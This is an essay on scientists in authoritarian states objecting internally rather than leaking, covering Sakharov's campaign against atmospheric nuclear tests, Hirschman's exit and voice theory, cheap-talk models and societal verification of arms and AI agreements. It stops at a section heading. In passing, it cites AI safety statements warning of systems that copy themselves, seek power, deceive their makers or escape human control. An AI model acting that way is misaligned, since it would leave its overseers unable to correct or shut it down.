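# Internal dissent by scientists in authoritarian states as an alternative to leaking

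## Objecting inside the state and reporting outside it

Scientists engage in internal dissent when they oppose a government's weapons or technology programme while continuing to work within the system that runs it. Such dissent has been fairly common in authoritarian states. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, campaigned within the Soviet system against atmospheric nuclear tests from 1957 to 1963. Since 2023 Chinese computer scientists have joined Western colleagues in signing public warnings about advanced artificial intelligence at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. Neither effort involved giving secrets to foreigners, but arms-control planners have often hoped that scientists would do so when their own government cheats. It is unclear how far objecting at home can replace reporting abroad.

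A scientist who thinks a secret programme is dangerous can write to the country's leader or, if the authorities allow it, sign a public statement. The scientist can also resign, though sometimes this is possible only in theory. States punish scientists hardest for passing documents to a foreign journalist or an international agency, or for leaving the country and telling another government everything they know.

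Objecting inside the state and reporting outside it differ in who hears the scientist and in what the scientist tells them. The message may be a judgement about policy, such as that a test will do more harm than good, or a fact the state is hiding, such as the location of an undeclared laboratory.

*Voice*, a term from the economist Albert Hirschman, means trying to change a policy by objecting to it, in private or in public, while remaining inside the system. The objector expresses a judgement, mainly to the people who can change the policy, who usually know the facts already. *External reporting*, or leaking, means giving foreign governments, international bodies or the press facts about a programme that the state wants hidden. *Defection* means leaving the country and telling a foreign government what one knows.

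An *approved statement* is a public statement by scientists that their government commissioned, cleared or knowingly tolerated. Like a leak, it reaches foreigners, but it contains nothing the government was determined to keep from them. It can also be voice, because the signatories may hope to influence their own government with the same text that the government hopes will impress foreigners.

Resignation does not fit neatly into either category. A scientist who resigns quietly conveys a judgement to superiors without disclosing facts to anyone, and loses the access that gave the objection its weight. *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history page from the American Institute of Physics, quotes Sakharov's recollection that he stayed in weapons work after 1963 partly because his presence might prove decisive in some later crisis.

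### Restraint and detection

Suppose two rival states agree to give up a dangerous weapon. Each needs the other to hold back, and needs a way to find out if it doesn't. *Restraint* means the state does not do the dangerous thing, whether or not outsiders can tell. *Detection* means outsiders find out the state is doing it.

Objecting inside the state and reporting outside it support each other. Szilard (1961) pointed out in *On Disarmament* that any great power could withdraw from a disarmament treaty, so each would have to convince the others that it was not cheating or see the treaty collapse. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reason similarly about AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, where they argue that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. *Verification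 for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise says that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying.

The claim that objecting internally can substitute for leaking could mean two things. It could mean that the leader listens and stops the programme, leaving nothing to leak. That is possible in principle, and whether it happens is a historical question. It could also mean that objecting internally gives outsiders the knowledge a leak would have given them. A private letter cannot do this. Even if the letter works, a rival government sees only that activity has ceased, and cannot tell whether the programme has ended or been hidden.

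Unlike internal objection, leaking directly helps outsiders detect a programme, but it restrains the programme only if they use the information well. They may instead speed up a programme of their own.

### Societal verification

*Societal verification* means checking compliance with an agreement through reports from citizens and employees. The physicist Joseph Rotblat coined the term in the early 1990s, but the idea is older. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, traces it to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, who, like Rotblat, had worked on the wartime American bomb project. By the late 1950s the idea had become a small field of study. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described a search for violations "in people, not in places".

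Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, set out the fullest early plan in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958). He proposed a treaty that would require every citizen to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would protect informants and help them move abroad. It would also constantly send itself test letters to check whether anyone was intercepting its mail.

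Melman argued that secret rearmament takes many people and that a single leak "would be sufficient to frustrate its use" (quoted in Bansak 2012). If each of *n* insiders would report with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 insiders and a probability of 1 per cent each, that is about 95 per cent. With 20 insiders it is 18 per cent. If the state frightens its 300 insiders until each has only a one in a thousand chance of reporting, it is 26 per cent. The argument is therefore weaker in a police state, which can keep the circle small and make people more afraid to talk. Its insiders are also not independent, since the same fear acts on all of them.

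Melman also cited a 1958 poll in which Gallup's institute and its affiliates asked people in six countries whether they would report someone who was secretly making forbidden weapons. Between 50 per cent (Britain) and 83 per cent (Japan) said yes, and scientists and engineers were more willing than the general public. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the question asked about "someone" in the country, as Portnoy (1971) noticed in *Arms Control Procedure*, so it is unclear how many respondents had their own government in mind. All six countries were also democracies. Melman had no comparable data for the Soviet Union, and he conceded that unless Soviet citizens became freer to dissent, inspection there would have to depend almost entirely on the inspectors.

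The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have no objection. Portnoy cites a *New York Times* report of September 1960 that Khrushchev had told a scientist he would sign such a proposal at any time. Szilard discussed the matter with Khrushchev in person on 5 October and had long private conversations about it in Moscow that December, which together convinced him that the Soviet Union would consider the idea seriously. But he distinguished between whether the Soviet government would be willing to create the conditions for reporting and whether it would be able to. An American president could go on television, blame any hidden bombs on overzealous agencies, and offer a million dollars, tax-free, to whoever exposed them. If Khrushchev said the same, Szilard thought, Soviet citizens might not believe that any agency would act against the government's orders. Anyone who suspected that the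 government itself had ordered the bombs hidden would have good reason to keep quiet.

Szilard proposed a game for the American side. The government would appoint small committees to hide real bombs and pay them a bonus for as long as the bombs stayed hidden. Each committee would write an account of how it had hidden its bomb, and the government would deposit the account in a sealed envelope with an international commission, among other envelopes containing blank paper. Citizens would hunt for the bombs and collect rewards. By occasionally opening a random sample of envelopes, foreign governments could estimate how long a hidden bomb usually survives, and that estimate would apply equally to any bomb hidden outside the game. Silence from a country's citizens is evidence of compliance only to the extent that they would have reported a violation. The scheme is eccentric, but it gives foreign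 governments a way to measure how likely such reports are.

Portnoy reduced the approach to four conditions. Enough people must be willing to report, have a secure channel and be able to recognise a violation, and the authority that receives the report must be able to check it. Closed societies do badly on the first three. Soviet compartmentalisation meant that a worker could help to build a forbidden missile without knowing it. Some writers Portnoy cites argued that autocracy would produce more informants than a free country, but he had no data from inside the Soviet Union to test the idea.

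Interest then faded, which the Princeton workshop report attributes to American fears of spying and, less visibly, to the rise of *national technical means*, which are a state's own instruments for watching others from outside, such as satellites, seismometers and air sampling. After the Cold War, Rotblat revived the proposal in *Societal Verification* (1993) because he thought instruments would never be good enough for a world without nuclear weapons. A detection rate of 90 to 95 per cent might be enough for other arms, but not where a handful of hidden warheads could let one state blackmail the rest.

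Rotblat accepted that most people expected citizens' reporting to fail in non-democratic countries, and he tried to answer them with the example of Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Either Iraq would refuse to sign the disarmament treaty and expose itself to sanctions, or it would sign and have to admit monitoring offices where Iraqis could make reports, and a few genuine ones would be enough. This argument only works if nearly every state has joined the treaty and the dictator honours its protections for informants. The one attempt to write such protections into a disarmament treaty failed when negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations adopted in 2017, considered a "Rotblat clause" but did not agree to it.

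Proposals for AI agreements have since included protections for whistleblowers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, centred on the United States and China, that forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum. They note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from retaliation by their governments. To make it harder for a state to block such reports, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to send relevant employees, in rotation, to a building that the foreign verifier controls. All visits would last equally long so that nobody could identify who had reported something. They acknowledge that, with enough compartmentalisation and loyalty, every accomplice might still lie.

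All of this depends on the suspected state's cooperation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) observes that without that cooperation, one country's whistleblower programme cannot easily reach insiders in another country's state projects. No treaty of the kind that Rotblat or Scher and colleagues describe is in force, so a Chinese or Russian scientist who reports to foreigners today has no such treaty's protection.

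### Background to the cases

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere throws up radioactive debris, or *fallout*, which winds carry across borders. Sakharov objected to fallout as a health hazard, and foreign governments could collect and analyse it. If the rock contains an underground explosion, most of the debris stays below the surface, and outsiders have to interpret the shaking of the ground instead. The Soviet Union announced a *moratorium*, a pause in testing without a binding treaty, in 1958, and Khrushchev revoked it in July 1961. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal.

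Soviet weapons scientists lived in guarded, closed towns that did not appear on public maps. Sakharov called his "the Installation". Residents needed permission to come and go, and security officers watched their contacts. The arrangement made leaking almost impossible, but it also gave the leading designers regular contact with the officials who ran the programme, which few other Soviet citizens had.

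China's AI scientists live more openly. They publish, travel and work for companies with foreign customers. But the Communist Party has committees throughout Chinese universities and in most large firms. By law the president of a public university works under the leadership of its Party committee, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work. When a prominent Chinese professor signs an international statement and keeps their job, one can reasonably infer that the authorities at least tolerated the signature. It is much harder to establish whether they also requested it.

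These scientists are concerned about *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The 2024 IDAIS statement from Venice, quoted at length in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, warned that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". According to Gardels, the earlier Beijing statement proposed prohibiting systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their makers.

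According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), secret AI research looks harder to detect than the covert weapons programmes of the past, because only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. In Sakharov's day, foreign instruments could do much of the detecting, partly because nuclear tests scattered debris. With AI, more of that work may fall to people.

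### Three questions for each case

A government that changes policy after a scientist objects may have had other reasons for the change. The order of events is therefore weak evidence that the objection influenced the policy, unless there is also evidence of who read it and what they did next.

A scientist has reported outside the state only if outsiders learned something they could check, such as the address of a data centre. An assurance that the government takes safety seriously does not count.

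Leakers face severe punishment almost everywhere, including in democracies such as Israel. Mordechai Vanunu told the British press about Israel's secret nuclear programme in 1986. HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* recounts how Israeli agents drugged and kidnapped him in Italy, after which he spent 18 years in detention. Authoritarian states differ in how severely they punish people for voicing objections. Rotblat listed Sakharov's later exile alongside Vanunu's imprisonment, although Sakharov had only said in public what he thought and had given away no secrets.

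## What theory predicts about private objections, public statements and leaks

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave (*exit*) or complain (*voice*). If customers simply switch brands, the firm has to guess why its sales fell. Complaining takes more effort, but managers learn what is wrong. Hirschman's third term, *loyalty*, is the attachment that makes some people stay and complain when they could have left.

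He thought that exit tends to weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a bad school move their children elsewhere, the school loses its most persistent critics, which the head may welcome. A state that lets discontented people leave should therefore hear fewer complaints than one that keeps them in.

A weapons scientist in a closed Soviet town had no exit except defection, so on this account any discontent should have led to voice. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1974 that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions. Someone who stays can also say nothing, and most people will stay silent where objecting is dangerous.

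A ruler may also have little reason to listen to someone who cannot leave. In 2017 William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned Hirschman's scheme into a game and concluded that voice has power only when the person using it could leave. In their game the government takes something from a citizen, who can then leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives it back only if it needs the citizen and the citizen would lose less by leaving than by accepting the loss. They give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments kept taxes on invested capital low without being asked, because the family could have moved its money abroad. A bomb designer meets only the first of the game's two conditions, because the state needs the designer badly but the designer has nowhere to go.

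Two things weaken this conclusion. First, scientists have a lesser kind of exit because they can stop trying. A state can keep a physicist in a laboratory, but it cannot easily tell whether the physicist is holding back ideas. Second, the government and the citizen in this game are fighting over a fixed sum, so only a threat can move the government. Many disagreements between scientists and rulers are not over a fixed sum. If a test will harm the ruler's own population, or an AI system might escape its makers' control, the ruler has his own reasons to want to know, and an objection can change the policy by informing him.

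Hirschman was wary of insiders who stay. His 1970 book discusses American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, heard them out and continued the policy. Their objections counted for less because they were predictable, and by staying they gave up the threat to resign in protest. The worse the policy became, the easier it was for them to believe that things would be worse still without them. Sakharov's reason for staying, that he might be decisive in some later crisis, resembles theirs, though it may still have been a good one.

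### East Germany and the revision of 1993

For most of East Germany's history, exit and voice had looked like alternatives, but in 1989 both grew at the same time. Large numbers of people fled to West Germany while growing crowds demonstrated in the main cities, and the combination brought the government down. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that this pattern was more complicated than earlier studies had found. He particularly credited Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist of religion, with pointing out that the events contradicted the 1970 model's treatment of exit and voice as rivals. One of the demonstrators' slogans was "We're staying here", which activists told Hirschman in 1992 had also meant "You won't get rid of us".

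On the revised account, other people's departures can strengthen the voice of someone who stays. A ruler who has just lost a physicist to a foreign government might try harder to satisfy the rest, though he might equally put more guards on them. The East German departures were public, so people who stayed could see how many others were unhappy. But a state will usually try to hide a defection from a secret programme, even from the defector's colleagues.

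Authoritarian governments also use exit for their own purposes. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* draws on more than 20,000 pages of declassified East German emigration applications. It argues that many autocracies let opponents leave so that the remaining population is more loyal, but punish people for applying so that only the most determined persist. A government cannot safely let someone leave who knows how its bombs work, so it has to keep dissident weapons scientists at home and either silence or tolerate them.

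### Why rulers hear so little

On 21 December 1989, four days before his death, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that Party officials had assembled, and it jeered. He looks astonished in the video. He had been in the Party since his early teens and ran one of the most repressive states in Europe, yet he apparently had no idea how unpopular he was.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter first printed in 1998, Wintrobe (2012) observes that a dictator cannot use force or vast sums of money to find out what his subjects really think of him. The more they fear him, the less willing they are to criticise him, so repression removes the information he needs to judge whether he is safe. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) re-examines the argument with a formal model and finds that the dilemma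 arises when the regime is repressive enough. His opponents are then unsure of his popularity too, which gives him some protection, but he still has to choose between two bad options without knowing how much support he has.

Wintrobe was writing about the leader's popularity. An honest answer about radioactive fallout is less dangerous to give, but officials still have some of the same fear, because the one who reports that a project is failing may have promised that it would work. Dictators' choice of subordinates adds to the problem. Egorov and Sonin (2024) note that dictators end up, "almost as a rule", without reliable information and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates, even though their survival depends on knowing what is going on.

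Timur Kuran, another economist, looked at the same silence from the subjects' side. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the term *preference falsification* for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. People who do this also mislead each other. Suppose ten scientists in a laboratory all privately oppose a project. One will object whatever the others do. Two more will join once two people have objected, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first scientist objects, and no one joins. But suppose one of the two who were waiting for a second objector becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That scientist joins the first, which brings in the third, and the rest follow one at a time until all ten have objected, even though private opinion has barely changed.

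A ruler can learn from a private letter without other scientists knowing about it, but a public petition shows them that they are not alone. A ruler who understands this would probably tolerate letters from a few trusted people well before he tolerates petitions, and insist on clearing any collective statement first. Kuran's argument also makes approved statements harder to interpret, since people who hide their views to avoid punishment may also sign a statement because their superiors want it signed.

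Arguably, a ruler should value an honest objector, especially one who has no political following and plainly wants the state to succeed. But even if he would benefit from listening, he still has to decide whether to believe what he hears.

### When advice is worth believing

Economists use *cheap talk* for statements that the speaker gives up nothing by making and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an adviser's interests differ from the listener's, the adviser can credibly report only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

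Suppose the danger of a project lies somewhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The ruler wants precautions that match the danger, and the scientist wants precautions one point higher. If the ruler believed the scientist's numbers, a scientist who put the danger at 4 would report 5. Once the ruler learned to subtract a point, the scientist would add another, and soon the ruler could no longer rely on precise numbers.

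The scientist can still credibly send a cruder message, "below 3" or "above 3", and the ruler responds with the midpoint of that range, 1.5 or 6.5. At a danger of exactly 3, the scientist wants precautions of 4, which is equally far from both responses. At every other level, the scientist does better by telling the truth. But if the scientist wants 2.5 or more extra points of precaution, the ruler learns nothing even from this message, because the scientist would always choose the more alarming option.

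Crawford and Sobel showed that messages can generally be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. A designer who is committed to the bomb but objects to one series of tests can therefore tell a ruler more than an equally honest pacifist who knows as much physics.

An adviser's bias, as well as interests similar to the leader's, can make advice useful. The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker may benefit from consulting biased advisers, including ones who share his own leaning. Myers (1998) applied this to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

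In a made-up example, a weapons enthusiast objects to 5 per cent of the tests that are worth doing and 30 per cent of those that are not. A pacifist objects to 70 per cent of the worthwhile tests and 95 per cent of the rest. If the ruler initially thinks a test has a 50 per cent chance of being a mistake, the enthusiast's objection raises that probability to 86 per cent. The pacifist's objection raises it only to 58 per cent, because the pacifist would probably have objected even to a worthwhile test.

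This means an inside objector loses credibility by objecting repeatedly. A leading bomb designer's first objection surprises the ruler, but by the fifth the ruler sees the designer as a pacifist, as happened to Hirschman's official dissenters. The ruler may also stop asking. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser who knows less, a better-informed one who is more biased, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the loyal adviser, because the informed one is more truthful when consulted alone. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. A scientist whose bias grows can therefore go from being the ruler's only adviser to not being consulted at all, while knowing just as much.

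Foreigners who read a public statement also have to ask how likely the scientists were to sign it if their government was complying, and how likely if it was not. Governments sometimes consult experts to persuade others rather than to learn, and foreigners can infer nothing about compliance from a statement that a government would have arranged whether or not it was complying. Signing also cannot reveal anything the scientists do not know. If none of the IDAIS signatories had heard of some secret project, they would have signed just as readily whether or not it existed.

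*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A leak that includes an address or a document falls somewhere between the two. People can forge documents or misunderstand what they saw, but an inspector or a satellite can at least look for a building at a given address.

### How an outside channel changes what happens inside

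Even an outside channel that nobody uses can affect decisions. *Whistleblowing* (Ting, 2008) models this with an employee, a manager and a politician. The employee's effort determines how good a project is. The manager then decides whether to approve it and whether to discipline the employee. The employee and the politician want only good projects to go ahead, while the manager may want to approve a bad one. The employee can blow the whistle to show the politician how good the project is, and the politician can then overrule the manager.

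A manager who expects this has less to gain from approving a bad project. But in the model, protecting whistleblowers also weakens the manager's ability to make employees work hard. If a manager cannot safely discipline anyone who might go to the politician, lazy employees benefit along with honest ones.

Ting had a democratic agency in mind, so applying the model to an authoritarian state requires deciding who the politician is. If it is the ruler, a scientist who writes to him over the heads of the ministry is a whistleblower in Ting's sense, although this is still voice because the message stays inside the system. This can benefit the ruler by giving him a check on his own officials. If the politician is a foreign government, the model fits badly, because the ruler is now the manager and a foreign government cannot simply overrule him. It can protest, impose sanctions or build the same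 weapon itself.

Complaints can also be too frequent. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy (2014)* models a higher court that relies on a whistleblower to report disobedient lower courts. In the model, whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare. It can make lower courts more obedient, but beyond a certain point more of it makes them less obedient. A whistleblower who wants exactly what the higher court wants complains too often. Foreign governments that receive dozens of alarming tips about a rival's laboratories face much the same problem, because each tip is less informative.

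The possibility of leaks could either help or harm people who object privately. A ruler who knows that his scientists could talk to foreigners has a reason to address their complaints before they leak, so the threat of a leak can strengthen private objections, as the Wallenbergs' threat of exit strengthened theirs. But he could also treat anyone who objects as a potential leaker and stop inviting them to meetings. Theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

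### An illustrative example

In an example with invented numbers, outsiders think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is secretly breaking an agreement it has signed. Out of 1,000 such situations, the state is cheating in 200 and complying in 800.

Scientists sign a public safety statement with probability 0.6 if the state complies and 0.5 if it cheats. A detailed leak appears with probability 0.1 if the state cheats, and a false or mistaken leak appears with probability 0.005 if it complies. By Bayes' rule, the chance of cheating after each observation is the number of cheating cases in which outsiders would make that observation divided by the number of all cases in which they would.

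| What outsiders see | Cases out of 1,000 | Of these, cheating | Estimated chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed statement | 580 | 100 | 17% |
| No statement | 420 | 100 | 24% |
| A detailed leak | 24 | 20 | 83% |
| No leak | 976 | 180 | 18% |

The statement moves the estimate by three percentage points, and the leak moves it by 63. But outsiders would see a statement in more than half of all cases and a leak in about one in 40. Usually they would have to rely on the absence of a leak, which here is about as informative as a signature.

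How much an observation changes the estimate depends on the ratio between its probability under cheating and its probability under compliance. A leak is 20 times as likely under cheating. If false leaks were ten times as common, with probability 0.05, the ratio would fall to two and a leak would raise the estimate only to 33 per cent. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Outsiders who initially put the chance of cheating at 2 per cent would reach only 29 per cent after a leak with the original ratio of 20, and would want more evidence before accusing anyone.

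A signature could be much stronger evidence of compliance if a cheating state found it hard to allow. Suppose the statement invited foreign inspectors into named data centres, so that scientists in a cheating state had only a 0.1 probability of signing. A signature would lower the estimated probability of cheating to 4 per cent. If a cheating state instead arranged statements as cover, raising the probability of signing to 0.7, a signature would raise the estimate slightly, to 23 per cent.

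Silence from many insiders can be stronger evidence against a violation than the absence of a leak is here. If 300 insiders each had a 1 per cent probability of reporting a violation, hearing from none of them would lower the estimated probability of a violation from 20 to about 1 per cent. If fear cut each insider's probability of reporting to 0.1 per cent, the estimate would fall only to 16 per cent.

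To extend the example from detection to restraint, suppose the state plans to cheat in 200 of the 1,000 cases, an insider objects to half of these plans, and the ruler drops a fifth of the plans the insider objects to. This prevents 20 violations, so the share of cases with cheating falls from 20 to 18 per cent, and outsiders detect none of the remaining cheating. If the insider had instead stayed silent and leaks had exposed a tenth of the violations, cheating would still have gone undetected in 18 per cent of cases, but outsiders would have known about it in the other 2 per cent and could have acted on it.

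The objector has stopped 20 violations, and the leaks have so far stopped none. But if the risk of exposure deters the state in a quarter of the cases where it would have cheated, cheating falls to 15 per cent, a larger reduction than the objector achieved. The objector's results depend just as much on how the ruler responds. If the ruler dropped half of the plans the insider objected to, cheating would also fall to 15 per cent.

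Private objections and leaks can also work together. If the objector prevents 20 violations and leaks expose a tenth of the remaining 180, about 16 per cent of cases involve undetected cheating. But if the ruler reacts to the leaks by shutting out everyone who objects, the state cheats in 20 per cent of cases again. Undetected cheating then occurs in 18 per cent of all cases, so the leaks only make up for the loss of the objector.

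### Rulers who punish all bad news

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener may ignore the adviser's message but does not punish him for it, whereas an authoritarian ruler can send him to a camp. Moderate punishment might make objections more believable, since people with trivial complaints would keep quiet and the ruler could assume that anyone still objecting had a serious reason.

This works only if the punishment deters trivial objections more than serious ones. A ruler who punishes all bad news deters both, and then hears no objections whether or not the project is safe. Such a ruler would learn a lot from the kind of surprising objection Calvert describes, one from a loyal adviser, but nobody would make it. In the example, if fear cuts the share of plans an insider objects to from half to one in twenty, cheating falls only from 20 to 19.8 per cent.

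A ruler may also fully understand an objection and reject it because he wants something else, as Khrushchev did when he rebuked Sakharov in July 1961 for meddling in politics. Better information would not have helped in that case. In the models, the ruler is one person who wants to make the right decision, and there are no rivals who would take a change of policy as weakness.

Fear also makes leaks less informative. If it reduces the chance of a genuine leak from 10 per cent to 1 per cent while false leaks stay as common as before, a leak raises the estimated probability of cheating from 20 per cent to only 33 per cent, and the absence of a leak leaves it at almost exactly 20 per cent.

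## Sakharov's campaign against atmospheric tests, 1957 to 1963

Historians know about Sakharov's campaign mainly from his own accounts. He wrote a short one in an autobiographical essay that The New York Review of Books printed in 1974, and a much longer one in his *Memoirs*, published in 1990, the year after he died. The two agree on the main events but not on every date or on exactly what people said. In both, he describes Khrushchev and Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, from memory, years later. The scientific article that began his campaign is firmer evidence because readers can check its arithmetic.

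### An article against the "clean bomb"

In 1957 American designers were working on a "clean" hydrogen bomb, which would get nearly all its energy from fusion and leave little radioactive debris from fission. Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of hydrogen bombs, had turned President Eisenhower against a test ban by arguing that continued testing would produce such weapons, as Frank von Hippel (2022) recounts in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, asked Sakharov to write an article denouncing the clean bomb.

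According to AIP, Sakharov treated this as more than a propaganda exercise. He later said that from 1957 onwards he felt responsible for fallout, partly because of public statements by Albert Schweitzer, Linus Pauling and others. In an article in December 1957, a Soviet colleague, O. I. Leipunskii, pointed out that fusion explosions release large numbers of neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Von Hippel thinks this article alerted Sakharov to the problem.

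Sakharov wrote a scholarly version, which the Soviet journal *Atomic Energy* published in June 1958, and a popular one. Khrushchev personally approved the popular version, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, an online biography that quotes the *Memoirs* at length. It came out that summer in several languages, in a magazine the Soviet government produced for foreigners, but Soviet readers could not get it.

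Khrushchev had good reason to approve. On 31 March 1958 he had announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did, and the United States and Britain had replied that they would finish their planned tests first. An article by a Soviet physicist about how many people each test would harm made the Americans look irresponsible.

Sakharov's campaign began with an approved statement on a subject his superiors had chosen, but he went further than they had asked. In the scholarly version, he wrote that continued testing "cannot be reconciled with humanity or international law". His estimate of the victims so far covered every country's tests, including those he had worked on.

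The American government was having the journal *Atomic Energy* translated, but von Hippel reports that nobody in the West took public notice of Sakharov's article, since he was unknown outside the Soviet weapons programme. Foreign readers could not tell that he designed hydrogen bombs, which was the best reason to pay attention to the article. Secrecy had removed most of the value that his approved statement might have had.

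Sakharov had worked from published measurements and ordinary nuclear physics, so his result leaked no secrets and foreign scientists could check it.

### The calculation

Sakharov's *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958) begins with the number of neutrons a bomb releases. A fission bomb yields about one spare neutron for every 120 million electronvolts of energy. For a fusion bomb that burns a compound of lithium and deuterium, he found one for every 110 million. A "clean" fusion bomb therefore releases about as many neutrons per megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT) as a fission bomb, some 2.25 × 10²⁶. Nitrogen in the air captures nearly all of them and becomes carbon-14.

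Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years (Sakharov used 5,570), during which it circulates through the air, the oceans and living things. Sakharov avoided the elaborate model needed to predict its path by using the carbon-14 that cosmic rays have always produced. He knew how many neutrons cosmic rays generate over the whole Earth each second, and how many carbon-14 atoms decay each second in a gram of natural carbon. Dividing the second number by the first gave him the chance that a carbon-14 atom created in the air would eventually decay inside any given gram of carbon, whatever route it took. That chance is only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, but one megaton creates so many atoms that each gram of carbon in circulation will undergo about 4.5 million extra decays.

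Since carbon makes up a fixed share of the human body, Sakharov could convert this into a dose of 0.00075 roentgens per megaton. A roentgen is an old unit, worth roughly a hundredth of the modern sievert. The dose is the total for a long succession of people living one after another while the carbon decays, so no one person receives all of it. He assumed that 30 billion people would be alive at any time, 10 or 11 times the population of his day.

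Sakharov then had to estimate the harm done by each roentgen. He assumed that there is no threshold below which radiation is harmless, and that harm rises in proportion to dose. On these assumptions, a tiny dose to billions of people can cause as many illnesses as a larger dose to fewer people. He reasoned that about 2 per cent of births involve a hereditary disease, that natural radiation causes 5 per cent of the mutations responsible, and that a person receives about 10 roentgens of natural radiation in a lifetime. These figures give one case of hereditary disease per 10,000 people for each roentgen.

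Adding cancer, early ageing and damage to the immune system, Sakharov put the full risk at three times as much. The effects he listed came to six times as much, but he considered some of them vague and used the lower figure.

Multiplying the population, the dose and the risk gives about 6,600 carbon-14 victims per megaton. Sakharov thought that all countries together had exploded 50 megatons so far, which meant 330,000 victims. Strontium and caesium, the better-known ingredients of fallout, added about half as many again, so he rounded the totals up to 10,000 people per megaton and 500,000 in all. Strontium and caesium would do their damage within two generations, while the carbon-14 cases would be spread over some 8,000 years. Von Hippel estimated that these would begin at about 40 a year.

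Sakharov says in his *Memoirs* that every megaton "costs the lives of 10,000 people" (quoted in sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*). The article supports a slightly weaker claim, because its total includes people with hereditary illnesses as well as people who die.

Teller and most of Sakharov's Soviet colleagues thought tests were practically safe, mainly because people receive far more radiation from natural sources, such as cosmic rays, than from fallout. Sakharov did not dispute this, but replied that the tests added victims to those of natural radiation, and that two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate without anyone concluding that war was normal. Others compared the victims to people who die in car accidents, as a consequence of progress. He answered that cars improve people's lives and kill only when someone is careless, and that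 a court can punish a careless driver. Every test, he argued, was certain to harm people, many of them in neutral countries or not yet born, and nobody could ever prove that a test had caused a particular death.

The two sides agreed that each individual's risk was very small but disagreed about whether a government may impose it on billions of people. The no-threshold assumption is the weaker part of Sakharov's case, since no one can directly observe harm from such small doses. Von Hippel accepts that the extra illnesses will never stand out in statistics from all the others. But the assumption remains standard in radiation protection.

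Von Hippel repeated the estimate using a modern radiation dose figure from a United Nations scientific committee and a modern cancer risk figure from the US National Academies. He applied them to all 440 megatons exploded in the atmosphere up to 1980. The dose and risk in Sakharov's column of the table follow from the values Sakharov used in 1958.

| | Sakharov, scaled to 440 megatons | Von Hippel |
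|---|---|---|
| Future population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Everyone's carbon-14 doses added together | about 100 million sieverts | 26 million sieverts |
| Serious health effects per sievert | 3% | 5–20% |
| People seriously affected | about 3 million | 1.3–5.2 million |

Sakharov assumed too many people and too low a risk, and the two errors roughly cancel out. His concern about hereditary disease has held up less well than his concern about cancer, because researchers have been unable to demonstrate inherited damage even among the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. He also underestimated the amount of testing. The true total by the end of 1957 was about 95 megatons, which by his own method would have given nearly twice as many victims.

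Pauling published a similar calculation in *Science* a few months later. He estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons would cause 55,000 children to be born with serious defects, and far more stillbirths and early deaths. He and Sakharov, who worked in a secret Soviet town, had reached the same kind of conclusion without any contact.

### How a bomb designer could reach Khrushchev

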